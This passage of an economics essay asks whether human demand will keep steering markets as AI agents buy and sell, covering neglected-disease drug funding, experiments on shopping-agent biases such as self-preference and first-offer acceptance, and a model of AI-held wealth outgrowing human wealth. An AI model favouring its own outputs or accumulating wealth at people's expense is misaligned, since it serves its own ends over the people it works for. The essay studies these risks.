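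Some of the money goes to non-profit drug developers. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), founded in 2003, has no laboratory of its own. It searches pharmaceutical companies' collections for promising compounds, raises money for clinical trials and relies on partners to manufacture the drugs. Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* describes how this worked for sleeping sickness. In 2005 DNDi started searching Sanofi's compounds and found fexinidazole, which another company had discovered in 1978. DNDi ran successful trials of the drug, which comes as tablets, unlike eflornithine. Sanofi secured approval and began donating it in 2018.

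In June 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered a still simpler treatment, acoziborole, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*. DNDi developed this single-dose cure with Sanofi. Cases of sleeping sickness have fallen by 98 per cent since 1999, according to allAfrica (2026). Better drugs account for only part of the decline, since health workers also screened villages and controlled the flies, but much of the money for that work also came from altruistic demand.

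The people who benefit from altruistic demand cannot renew it when donors withdraw. In 2025 the United States withdrew nearly all its support for work on diseases of poverty, which Devpolicy Blog describes as a severe blow to the non-profit developers. Funding for treatment also fell. By January 2026 governments had pledged $11.85 billion of the $18 billion that the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria needed for the next three years, and all but one of its ten leading donors had reduced their pledges, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* (2026). The American budget for 2026 cut the State Department's global health programmes by a less drastic 6 per cent, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026). Companies had been withdrawing for longer. Their research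 spending on neglected diseases fell from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, and the number of DNDi's pharmaceutical partners fell from 15 in 2015 to five, according to Swissinfo.

Donors also have their own wants. A manager at another non-profit developer told Swissinfo that parliamentarians now ask how the money will benefit their own population. Rich countries already spend about 90 per cent of their funding for global health research at home, according to Devex. With less money available, funders have even suggested what Anderson calls "natural selection" among the non-profit developers. Donors would then decide which developers survive, and one that served patients well could still fail if a donor lost interest.

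Governments have also tried to create a market instead of paying for the research themselves. The US Congress introduced priority review vouchers in 2007. A company that wins American approval for a drug against a neglected disease receives a voucher for a faster review of another drug, with a target of six months instead of ten. The company can sell the voucher, and a manufacturer with a likely bestseller may pay $100 million or more to start selling the drug four months earlier. The patients who use that drug thus end up financing treatment for a neglected disease.

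The evidence that vouchers lead to new drugs is weak. In 2014 a Canadian company, Knight Therapeutics, received a voucher for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, and sold the voucher for $125 million, although India had approved the drug twelve years earlier. The voucher did not oblige Knight to sell the drug cheaply to those who needed it. Moxidectin, for river blindness, is a better example of a voucher aiding development, because the drug's non-profit developer used the prospect of one to attract an investor. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found only a few studies of how vouchers affect drug development, and these had detected little or no effect.

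An advance market commitment is a promise, made before companies invest in supplying a product, to buy it if it meets certain standards. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes fatal pneumonia in small children. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their doses, and in return promised to supply the rest for no more than $3.50. Manufacturers are often reluctant to build a factory for a poor country's vaccine because they fear that the only large buyer will then beat down the price, and the commitment dealt with that fear.

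By 2020 the programme had helped vaccinate more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to the economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder. They also found that coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. But Americans had been buying a pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, and two of the three vaccines in the programme were close to completion when it began, so the commitment mostly paid for factories and low prices. It is still unclear whether a similar promise would lead a company to start developing a vaccine from scratch.

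### When richer buyers want the same thing

Markets serve poor patients best when rich patients have the same disease. Suppose the two groups in the earlier example, 1 million people who can each pay $1,000 and 50 million who can each pay $2, needed the same pill for the same disease. The first group's payments would cover the $500 million of research. If a course of pills cost $1 to make, a manufacturer could sell it to the second group for $2 and still profit.

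HIV is close to this case, and Pedrique and colleagues left it out of their count of neglected diseases. Most people with the virus live in poor countries, but it also infects Americans and Europeans, whose insurers and governments made the drugs profitable. The drug combinations introduced in 1996 cost over $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered one for $350, and prices later fell below $100. Poor countries and their donors had to pay for manufacture and delivery, but not for the original research. Even that smaller bill depends on donors, and donor governments' spending on HIV fell by 25 per cent in 2025, to $6.2 billion, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025*.

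For ivermectin, the richer customers were farmers. Merck introduced the drug in 1981 to treat parasites in livestock, and it became one of the best-selling veterinary drugs in the world. It also kills the larvae of the worm that causes river blindness. In 1987 Merck promised to give it away to treat that disease for as long as anyone needed it. The company could easily afford this because veterinary sales had already paid for the research.

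This benefit ends when rich and poor people need different things. Few babies in rich countries are born with HIV, because their mothers receive treatment during pregnancy, and child-friendly versions of HIV drugs came years after the adult ones. Newborns with malaria had no treatment designed for them until Novartis and the non-profit Medicines for Malaria Venture developed one, which the World Health Organization approved for international purchase in April 2026. Demand from rich buyers can also keep prices high. Swissinfo reports that a patented hepatitis C drug cost $11,000 in Malaysia, whereas DNDi's alternative initially sold there for less than $300.

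### Difficult science, weak health systems and patents

Neglected diseases may also lack drugs because some of them are hard to treat. Decades of well-funded research have still not produced an HIV vaccine. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, a more difficult disease has a higher research cost *K* and so needs a larger market to attract any research. But difficulty can't explain why fexinidazole sat unused for 27 years, or why the manufacturer of eflornithine gave up a drug that worked. Swissinfo notes that non-profit developers usually work with existing compounds that companies had not pursued because the financial prospects were poor. These developers naturally choose the more promising compounds, so we can't infer from their successes how many neglected diseases could be treated if funding were the only thing that changed.

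Weak health systems are a second possible cause. In central Cameroon, community health workers had gone from door to door with ivermectin every year since 1994. When American aid stopped, so did nearly all of this work, and in 2025 Cameroon treated neglected tropical diseases in only one district, with leftover stock. Trud's *Защо „библейските болести“ могат да се появят отново в Африка*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by the New York Times, reports that drug companies were willing to go on donating medicines worth nearly $1 billion a year. But American money had paid for the lorries and many of the wages, and free drugs were not enough without them. A shortage of lorries and wages is largely a shortage of purchasing power, though, and researchers can design drugs that are easier to deliver if someone pays them to. Treatment with eflornithine alone required 56 infusions over two weeks,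 which few rural clinics could manage, whereas acoziborole requires one dose of tablets.

Patents explain high prices better than they explain missing drugs. They kept the hepatitis C drug out of reach for many patients who could have afforded a copy. But any patent on fexinidazole from the 1970s would have expired before DNDi found the drug, and no maker of cheap copies had taken it up. Stronger patents don't solve the problem either, because a monopoly on selling to people with no money is worth very little. The economists Kyle and McGahan found that when developing countries introduced patents on medicines, companies did not do more research on the diseases most common there.

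### People as the customers with less money

Patients with neglected diseases get what richer buyers also want and what others are willing to give them. The same would apply to any group with many needs and little money. If AI systems came to account for most spending, it could apply to people in general, though the comparison is imperfect.

People could have a small share of spending and still be rich, unlike neglected patients, who are poor in absolute terms. A market of $1 billion covers a research cost of $500 million whether the rest of the economy is $10 billion or $10 trillion. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people had 1 per cent of it, they would have ten times as much to spend as they do today. They would be in the patients' position only if other buyers drove up the price of things people need, such as land or energy, faster than people's incomes rose.

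Drugs are also unusually expensive to develop. A company may be able to adapt an AI agent to a small group of customers by rewriting its prompt, which would make even a tiny market worth serving. AI could also reduce the cost of research. If the drug for 50 million poor patients cost $50 million to develop instead of $500 million, their $100 million would cover it. Neglect would then be worst for products that remained costly to develop and test.

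However, people might benefit less from sharing demands with AI systems than poor patients have from sharing demands with rich ones. A pill that works in Boston works in Kinshasa because the patients have the same kind of body. AI systems would have no use for HIV drugs. They would buy electricity and computer chips, so their spending might give people cheaper power but not better medicine. People would then depend more on altruistic demand, and it is uncertain whether AI systems would provide any.

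People with sleeping sickness also started from a weaker position than humanity as a whole does. They never owned the companies that made their drugs, and they had no vote in the countries that decided how much aid to send. Humans still own nearly all the world's capital and elect many of its governments. They would have to lose much of that wealth and political power before a company had the same reason to ignore them.

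## Does trade between AI agents weaken human demand?

The volume of trade between AI agents is a poor measure of whose wants it serves, because many purchases are only steps towards a later purchase. If agents did most of the buying and selling, people could seem to lose influence even if they kept all their money. An agent that deals with other agents all day may never encounter a human customer.

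Suppose a woman pays $1 to a firm that delivers lunches. AI agents run this firm and every other firm in the economy, and each firm spends 80 per cent of its revenue on supplies from the others. The lunch firm pays its suppliers 80 cents, they pay theirs 64 cents, and so on. The sales add up to $1/(1 − 0.8) = $5, of which $4 is trade between agents.

All of that $4 is derived demand, meaning demand for inputs that exists only because someone wants the final product. If the woman skips lunch, the whole $5 of sales disappears. Each firm keeps 20 per cent of its revenue for wages, profits and taxes, a total of $1 across all the firms, so her dollar becomes income exactly once. If firms specialised more and spent 95 per cent of their revenue on each other, her dollar would produce $20 of sales, $19 of them between agents. Trade between agents would be nearly five times as large, but the human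 share of final demand would still be 100 per cent.

The link to human buyers would break if AI systems kept the profits and spent them for their own purposes, or if firms kept investing with no one to consume what they produced. Trade between agents doesn't imply either. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that demand for the agents is also derived, meaning that people want them for what they help people get. For example, someone might have an agent compile prices for gas grills because it helps them buy one.

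The woman's dollar reaches every firm in the chain, but she chooses only the first, which is still a problem for selection. The lunch firm's agent chooses the caterer, and the caterer's agent chooses the farm. If the soup is bad, she orders elsewhere next time, which gives the lunch firm a reason to drop the caterer. Her demand can influence agents she has never heard of, but only if she notices the fault and someone can trace it to its source.

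### What delegation loses

Each agent in a chain has to work out what the previous one wanted, and small differences in how reliably they do this have a large effect over many steps. If each step preserves 95 per cent of what the buyer wanted, ten steps preserve 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, ten steps preserve about 90 per cent, and at 90 per cent per step, about 35 per cent.

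Shahidi and colleagues say such losses occur because people can't state all their preferences and agents misinterpret some of what people do state. The losses should be greater when preferences are complicated. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one may care about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things.

Visa tested a single step of delegation in a benchmark published in November 2026. It gave 22 models from 12 developers 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. In one task, a customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended. The model has to ask questions to learn that the customer also has a budget, plays games and needs a particular video format for family recordings. The models passed 57.2 per cent of attempts, with individual models ranging from 28.9 to 82.2 per cent. More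 than half of the failed attempts still ended in a purchase, so in roughly 23 per cent of all attempts the model bought something that did not meet the customer's requirements, or bought it without asking enough questions to justify the choice.

Multiplying Visa's pass rate by itself ten times would wrongly treat failures as independent. The models passed all three attempts at a task 34.2 per cent of the time, whereas independent failures at a uniform rate would give only 19 per cent. Failures must therefore cluster in particular tasks or models, so losses in a chain could overlap. The wants that firms pass on are also often simpler than those they receive. The lunch firm needs to know about the woman's allergies, but the firm that makes its boxes only needs the dimensions. Most of the loss may occur at the first step, where an agent has to understand a person.

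### What shopping agents choose

An agent can also understand its instructions and still have preferences that its principal does not share. To find out what these are, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time in two rows of four, using Amazon listings for items such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. They asked three models to pick a good product for a typical person, and created 500 versions of the page for each type of product. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added labels like "Sponsored" to some listings, so that they could measure the effect of each change.

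The table gives the effect on a product that a model would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models also preferred cheaper products, about as strongly as human shoppers do. But position also affected their choices. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini, the same seller could raise the price by only 17 per cent. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and they had similar biases when given a plain text list.

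The models sometimes failed to choose a product that was clearly the best. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9 per cent of the time. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 chose another 28.7 per cent of the time. Newer models generally made fewer such mistakes than older ones, but an update can also bring new biases. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release favoured those in the top row. Such a change can suddenly shift demand between sellers even though customers' preferences have stayed the same.

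Models may also favour text written by other models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues, including Kulveit, tested this in *AI–AI bias* (2025). They gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. They showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first. They also asked 13 research assistants to choose between descriptions without knowing who had written them.

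| Item described | Model that wrote the AI version | People choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

If the models were just recognising better writing, people should have agreed with them. People roughly did for films, but they disagreed very strongly for products. Thirteen people are too few to show what people in general prefer, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The buyer would have received the same product either way, so such a bias would first hurt sellers who write their own advertisements. In an actual market, though, competing advertisements are for different products, and the text a model prefers may describe the worse one.

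Hiring is a similar case. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied what happens when applicants use models to polish their résumés and employers use models to screen them. An early version of its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reported that models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the quality of the content was held constant. The bias against résumés written by people ranged from 68 to 88 per cent. If this holds up, applicants would do best to use the same model as the employer. A lineage could then spread among applicants because it had already spread among employers, even if it served neither group better than its rivals.

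These biases affect selection differently from random mistakes. An agent that sometimes picks the wrong toothpaste at random weakens the reward for making good toothpaste, while one that consistently picks the top row rewards firms for getting into that row, and they can spend money on that instead of on the toothpaste.

### Markets with agents on both sides

Such biases may interact when agents also sell. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets in which agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent could search for restaurants, question the restaurants' agents, receive offers and pay. The researchers gave a purchase no value unless it met every requirement,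 and measured success as the value minus the price.

The agents usually accepted the first offer they received, doing so 60 to 100 per cent of the time depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, took the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent of the time when hiring contractors. Accepting the first adequate offer does little harm if the offers are similar, but a restaurant with such customers would gain more from replying a second sooner than from improving its food.

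In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent received a budget of $100. The agents then haggled on their own and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. One agent guessed its principal's tastes well but bought him a snowboard he already owned.

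The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of them, it secretly gave each participant a 50 per cent chance of being represented by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the more powerful Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent, but the same buyer got it for $38 when the agent was Haiku.

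The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and that of Opus's deals at 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in these two markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was small, and the participants worked for Anthropic, which sells the better model. Still, they had seen the results of all four markets, while ordinary customers would see only one. If customers can't tell that their agent gets worse prices, they have no reason to leave it, and targeting accuracy falls. An outside service could help by comparing many agents on the same purchases, as Anthropic did.

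### Sellers who write for agents

Sellers have begun to adapt to AI buyers. The trade publication PYMNTS reports in *The Agent Advantage* that 85 per cent of the merchants it surveyed had revised their product titles, descriptions or images for AI systems. None of the surveyed merchants who sell through their own site or app could consistently trace a visit from an AI tool to a completed sale. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), the research firm Gartner found that 39 per cent of senior marketers had tailored product information, prices or offers to decisions made by machines.

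Allouah and colleagues tested how much a seller can gain this way. They recorded what each shopping agent chose in 200 trials, then gave a second model one product's description and the market shares of its competitors. This model rewrote the description to appeal to the shopping agent, with instructions not to invent features. The researchers then repeated the trials. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but a few had very large effects, including one that raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points with Gemini.

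The phone case itself had not changed, and the new description did not help the agent match it to a particular person, since the imaginary customer had no special requirements. The description may have made a real advantage of the case clearer, or it may have contained phrases that make Gemini more likely to pick a product. In El and Zou's experiments on persuasion, language models stood in for human audiences, who might have responded differently. A shopping agent is the actual audience, so a seller who learns which descriptions it favours doesn't need to appeal to anyone else until the customer receives the product.

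Some sellers will also lie. In the Microsoft experiments, sellers won business from several of the weaker models with fake awards and similar tricks, but most of the stronger models were largely unaffected.

### The case that agents strengthen human demand

Human shoppers have biases too, and sellers have learned over a century to exploit them. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could make human preferences count for more. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices, negotiating and enforcing contracts, strongly influence how people organise an economy. If agents can do this work for almost nothing, people should get closer to what they want.

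AI agents could make companies respond more closely to what people want. Many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone, and phone companies profit from the mistake. An agent could check the customer's usage and pick a better contract. It could also compare far more sellers than a person has time for, and haggle with all of them at once for months. As agents directed more money to good products, companies would get a clearer signal of what people want and have less reason to invest in persuading them to buy something else. Agents might even help people discover their own preferences. A house-hunter's agent could notice that she keeps returning to houses with large windows near parks, although she never asked for either.

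Agents could also shorten the chain. If a woman's agent buys directly from the manufacturer, her wishes pass through fewer intermediaries. With the illustrative loss of 5 per cent per step, 86 per cent of what she wanted would survive three steps, compared with 60 per cent after ten.

The experiments partly support this argument. When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, the stronger models did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items on its menu. The agents could ask about things like outdoor seating or live music, information that wasn't available to the rule. A preference that would have been too much trouble to communicate could therefore affect which restaurant got the order.

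But the agents did not make good use of a wide choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. The agents in the mock shop also responded to marketing, although the argument predicts that they would ignore it. They were less likely to choose sponsored products but strongly favoured the "Overall Pick", a label that the shop awards.

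None of these experiments measured how well people do the same shopping themselves, so they can't show whether delegation makes people better or worse off overall. An agent that misses the cheapest stapler 9 per cent of the time may still choose better than a tired person who buys the first one on the page. The models tested are also out of date, although the failures in Visa's newer benchmark suggest that agents still have trouble finding out what customers want.

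Shahidi and colleagues have doubts too. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but those differences largely persisted. Companies may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare, or use what agents reveal about customers to charge each one as much as possible. When agents make applying for a job almost effortless, employers may receive so many applications that they choose worse candidates.

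Whether trade between agents weakens human demand depends a great deal on who supplies the agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop or platform provides as a bowling alley provides shoes. Bowling-shoe agents are convenient but may steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most, unless the law imposes a duty of loyalty to the customer. Platforms can also block outside agents. Digiday reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse agent from its shop while continuing to develop its own shopping agents.

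### How much agents buy today

Payment companies began promoting shopping by agents before agents did much of it. In December 2025, Visa announced that agents had completed "hundreds" of purchases in its pilot projects and predicted that millions of people would use agents to buy things by the 2026 holiday season, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) listed launches by Stripe, PayPal, Mastercard, Amazon and others, but also cited the research firm Forrester's view that agents could not yet start and complete payments without human intervention.

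Purchases have since grown quickly from almost nothing. Daily spending through Stripe's wallet for AI agents rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November 2026, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports, but Stripe did not disclose the amounts. Agents accounted for around 500 of Uber's roughly 320 million rides and orders in the last week of October, or about one in 640,000. Mastercard's chief executive told investors that the market was in its "early days" and that the numbers were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

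Black Friday, on 27 November, was the first big test of AI shopping agents. Coin-Turk's Turkish report *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* cites data from Accertify, a fraud-prevention company. Accertify found that agents placed orders at 55 per cent of the retailers it examined but made well under 1 per cent of all purchases. Agents spent 95 per cent more through Stripe's wallet than on the previous Friday, but daily online retail spending in the United States rose from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion over the same week, according to Adobe. If Stripe's customers are typical, agents' share of online spending was lower on Black Friday than a week earlier.

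Most of these figures cover agents buying from ordinary shops, not trade between agents. They also come from companies that sell services for online shopping, and none gives a total for the whole market. Transaction counts can be especially misleading because the payments may be tiny. Coin-Turk reports that agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or about 5 cents each.

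AI has more influence on what people buy than these figures suggest. Two-thirds of shoppers use it at least sometimes to choose products, according to a Kantar survey cited by Inc. Russia, but more than half prefer to make the final decision themselves. A model's preference for the top row or for text written by another model can therefore already affect what shoppers see, but for now most of them look at the product and the price before they pay.

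## How could the human share of income and wealth fall?

People's ability to spend depends on what they earn from work and what they own, and AI could reduce each in a different way. If machines do more of the work, wages become a smaller share of total income and profits grow. But the human share of income and wealth falls only if something other than a human comes to own the wealth or collect the income.

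### The labour share today

The labour share is the part of total income paid for human work. In American business outside farming, it fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *a new low for american workers*, 2026) to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Across the whole economy, pay and benefits fell from a peak of about 58 per cent of gross domestic income in 1970 to 49.6 per cent (Hindustan Times, *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*). So the steady 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues cited no longer describes the United States. The world average is about 53 per cent, according to International Labour Organization figures in Kıvanç (2026), *Ücretin GSYH'deki payı Türkiye'de %34,5, dünyada %53*, but countries differ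 widely, from 71.1 per cent in Switzerland to 27.5 per cent in Qatar.

Pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. Since the end of 2000, American output per hour has risen by 66 per cent and hourly pay, after inflation, by 25 per cent (part of the gap comes from using two different measures of inflation). AI did not start the decline in labour's share, which began in the 1970s and which economists attribute to computers, cheap imports, the growth of a few very productive firms and weaker unions. Much of the recent drop comes from higher profits, which reached a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income, up from an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic.

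### How easily machines replace workers

Whether the labour share keeps falling depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch from workers to machines when workers become relatively more expensive. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, the elasticity is 2 when firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, and 0.5 when they use 5 per cent more.

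Economists often assume that this elasticity, *σ*, is constant. Let *k* be the amount of capital per worker and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much production relies on capital. If capital and labour each earn what the last unit of them adds to output, capital's share of income is

*s* = *a k*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) / [*a k*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + 1 − *a*]

and the labour share is 1 − *s*. If *σ* is greater than one, the exponent is positive, so as *k* grows without limit the terms with *k* swamp the rest and capital's share tends to one. If *σ* is less than one, the exponent is negative and capital's share tends to zero. At exactly one, the share stays at *a* forever. The table shows what happens to an economy in which capital starts with 40 per cent of income.

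| Elasticity | Capital's share after capital per worker grows 10-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 51% | 63% | 81% |
| 2 | 68% | 87% | 99% |

When the elasticity is low, capital owners reduce their own income by adding more capital. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer, so if the owners of hammers keep making more, the rent on each hammer falls faster than the number of hammers rises. The carpenters' pay goes up because there are too few of them to use all the hammers.

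Historical evidence points to an elasticity below one. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, cites a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this to be a very robust result for the United States. The essay also notes that among countries with the latest technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Capital per worker has grown hugely since the Industrial Revolution, but capital's share has not vanished, because most inventions have saved labour. An invention that lets one worker do the job of two has the same effect in the formula as adding a second worker.

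### Would automation bring the labour share to zero?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless wars or other shocks interrupt it. His argument required an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Once machines can do all the work, the supply of labour no longer limits production, and extra robots stay useful however many there already are. Capital's share of income then rises towards one.

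They don't require every job to disappear, only that each human product have a machine-made alternative close enough that people don't shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. Absolute wages might even be very high, but in their view high wages can't protect the labour share indefinitely. If the economy keeps growing and labour's share stays above some minimum, wages must grow without limit. Eventually a worker will cost more than a machine that can do the same job, and firms will buy the machine.

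Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, but objects that a rising share is very different from a share of 100 per cent. With an elasticity above one, the return on capital falls towards a positive floor as capital accumulates. Savers will keep adding capital only if the return covers depreciation plus what they require for waiting. Albrecht suggests that fast progress could make AI hardware lose 30 per cent of its value a year, because next year's model makes it obsolete. If savers also want 3 per cent for waiting, investments have to return 33 per cent. Capital can grow forever only if the floor is higher than that.

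If the floor is below the hurdle, accumulation stops when capital's share of income reaches (floor ÷ hurdle)^(*σ*−1). With a floor of 25 per cent, a hurdle of 33 per cent and an elasticity of 2, capital gets about 76 per cent of income and workers keep 24 per cent. Nobody knows what the floor would be in an automated economy. Robots that build robots would raise it by removing bottlenecks, as Albrecht recognises, while scarce land or energy would lower it.

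In the constant-elasticity model, workers still earn as much as it costs to have a machine do the same job, even if machines are perfect substitutes for them. Their share of income vanishes only as machines multiply or become much cheaper. Albrecht's claim that perfect substitutes would make labour worthless at once is therefore too strong.

A different objection is that for some work no machine is a close substitute. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that people will go on wanting human art, human company and human podcasters because they are human. He also points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to about 1 per cent two centuries later, as people moved into jobs nobody in 1810 could have imagined. But machines could not do most of those new jobs, so the precedent is weak evidence about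 what happens when machines can. His claim about preferences is more relevant. If machines made goods cheaper and people spent most of the savings on human performers and carers, the labour share could even rise.

Thompson's argument matters less for the human share than it first appears to. AI systems with their own money might not share people's taste for human podcasters. If only people pay for human work, all the money for it comes from other people. A singer and a painter who hire each other both have more income on paper, but together they can't buy any more electricity than before. Demand for human work could therefore spread money among people effectively without bringing in more from the rest of the economy.

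### Where the lost wages go

Today people own the capital, so when an AI agent replaces a bookkeeper, the money that paid the salary goes to other people, whether the employer, the agent's developer or, through lower prices, the customers. The American labour share has fallen by about 11 percentage points since 2000, while the human share of income has stayed close to 100 per cent. If the labour share fell to zero while people still owned the capital, the human share would not fall, but far fewer people would receive the income.

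Trammell and Patel give the distribution of publicly traded shares among American households in 2023. Suppose that a hundred people lived entirely on dividends from those shares, which came to $10 million a year in total:

| Group | Share of all stocks | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 person | 54% | $5,400,000 |
| Next 9 | 39% | about $433,000 |
| Next 40 | 6% | $15,000 |
| Poorest 50 | 1% | $2,000 |

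A company that sold AI agents to these people would lose 1 per cent of its market if it ignored the poorer half. The richest tenth would make up 93 per cent of that market.

Stock ownership is more unequal than wealth as a whole, since many Americans of modest means own a house. Trammell and Patel doubt that owning a house would help them much. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being close to other people, and neither is much use to a robot factory. The price of a median American house, about $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Poor countries would also be worse placed than they are today. They have grown quickly by importing equipment for workers who lacked productive jobs, and they can't grow this way once equipment no longer needs workers.

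### How quickly ownership could shift

Suppose that some wealth belongs to AI systems, either in law or because no human being has any claim on it. (Whether the law allows this is a separate matter.) Call this wealth *A* and human-held wealth *H*, and let them grow at yearly rates *g*~A~ and *g*~H~, compounded continuously. The growth gap *d* is *g*~A~ − *g*~H~. After *t* years, the ratio of AI-held to human-held wealth is

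*A*/*H* = (*A*₀/*H*₀) × *e*^(*dt*)

where *A*₀ and *H*₀ are the starting amounts. The human share of wealth is 1/(1 + *A*/*H*). Only the gap matters, not how fast either side grows. The same equation describes two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates, with dollars in place of cells.

If people start with 99 per cent of wealth, the ratio of non-human to human wealth starts at 1 to 99. The human share falls to half when *e*^(*dt*) reaches 99, which takes ln(99)/*d* years. That is about 92 years with a gap of 5 percentage points and about 23 years with a gap of 20 points.

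| Growth gap | Human share falls from 99% to 98% | To 50% | To 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 70 years | 460 years | 919 years |
| 5 points | 14 years | 92 years | 184 years |
| 20 points | 3.5 years | 23 years | 46 years |

The decline starts slowly. With a gap of 5 points, people lose one percentage point in the first 14 years, but more than one a year around the halfway mark. Starting with less AI-held wealth delays the decline surprisingly little. If AI systems began with a tenth as much, the halfway mark would come 46 years later at a gap of 5 points and less than 12 years later at a gap of 20.

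People could grow very rich even as their share of wealth fell. If human wealth grew by 5 per cent a year and AI-held wealth by 10, after 92 years people would be 99 times as rich but would own half of all wealth.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the growth gap is unlikely to stay the same for a century. A war, a tax or a change in the law could suddenly alter the gap or transfer the wealth itself.

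### What creates a gap

An owner's wealth grows by its investment returns plus any other income, minus spending. If a fund earns 10 per cent a year and its human owners spend half of that, the fund grows at 5 per cent. If an AI system held the same investments and spent nothing, its wealth would grow at 10 per cent. Wages narrow this gap because people can save part of them. As wages fall, people lose a way to build wealth that doesn't require already owning assets.

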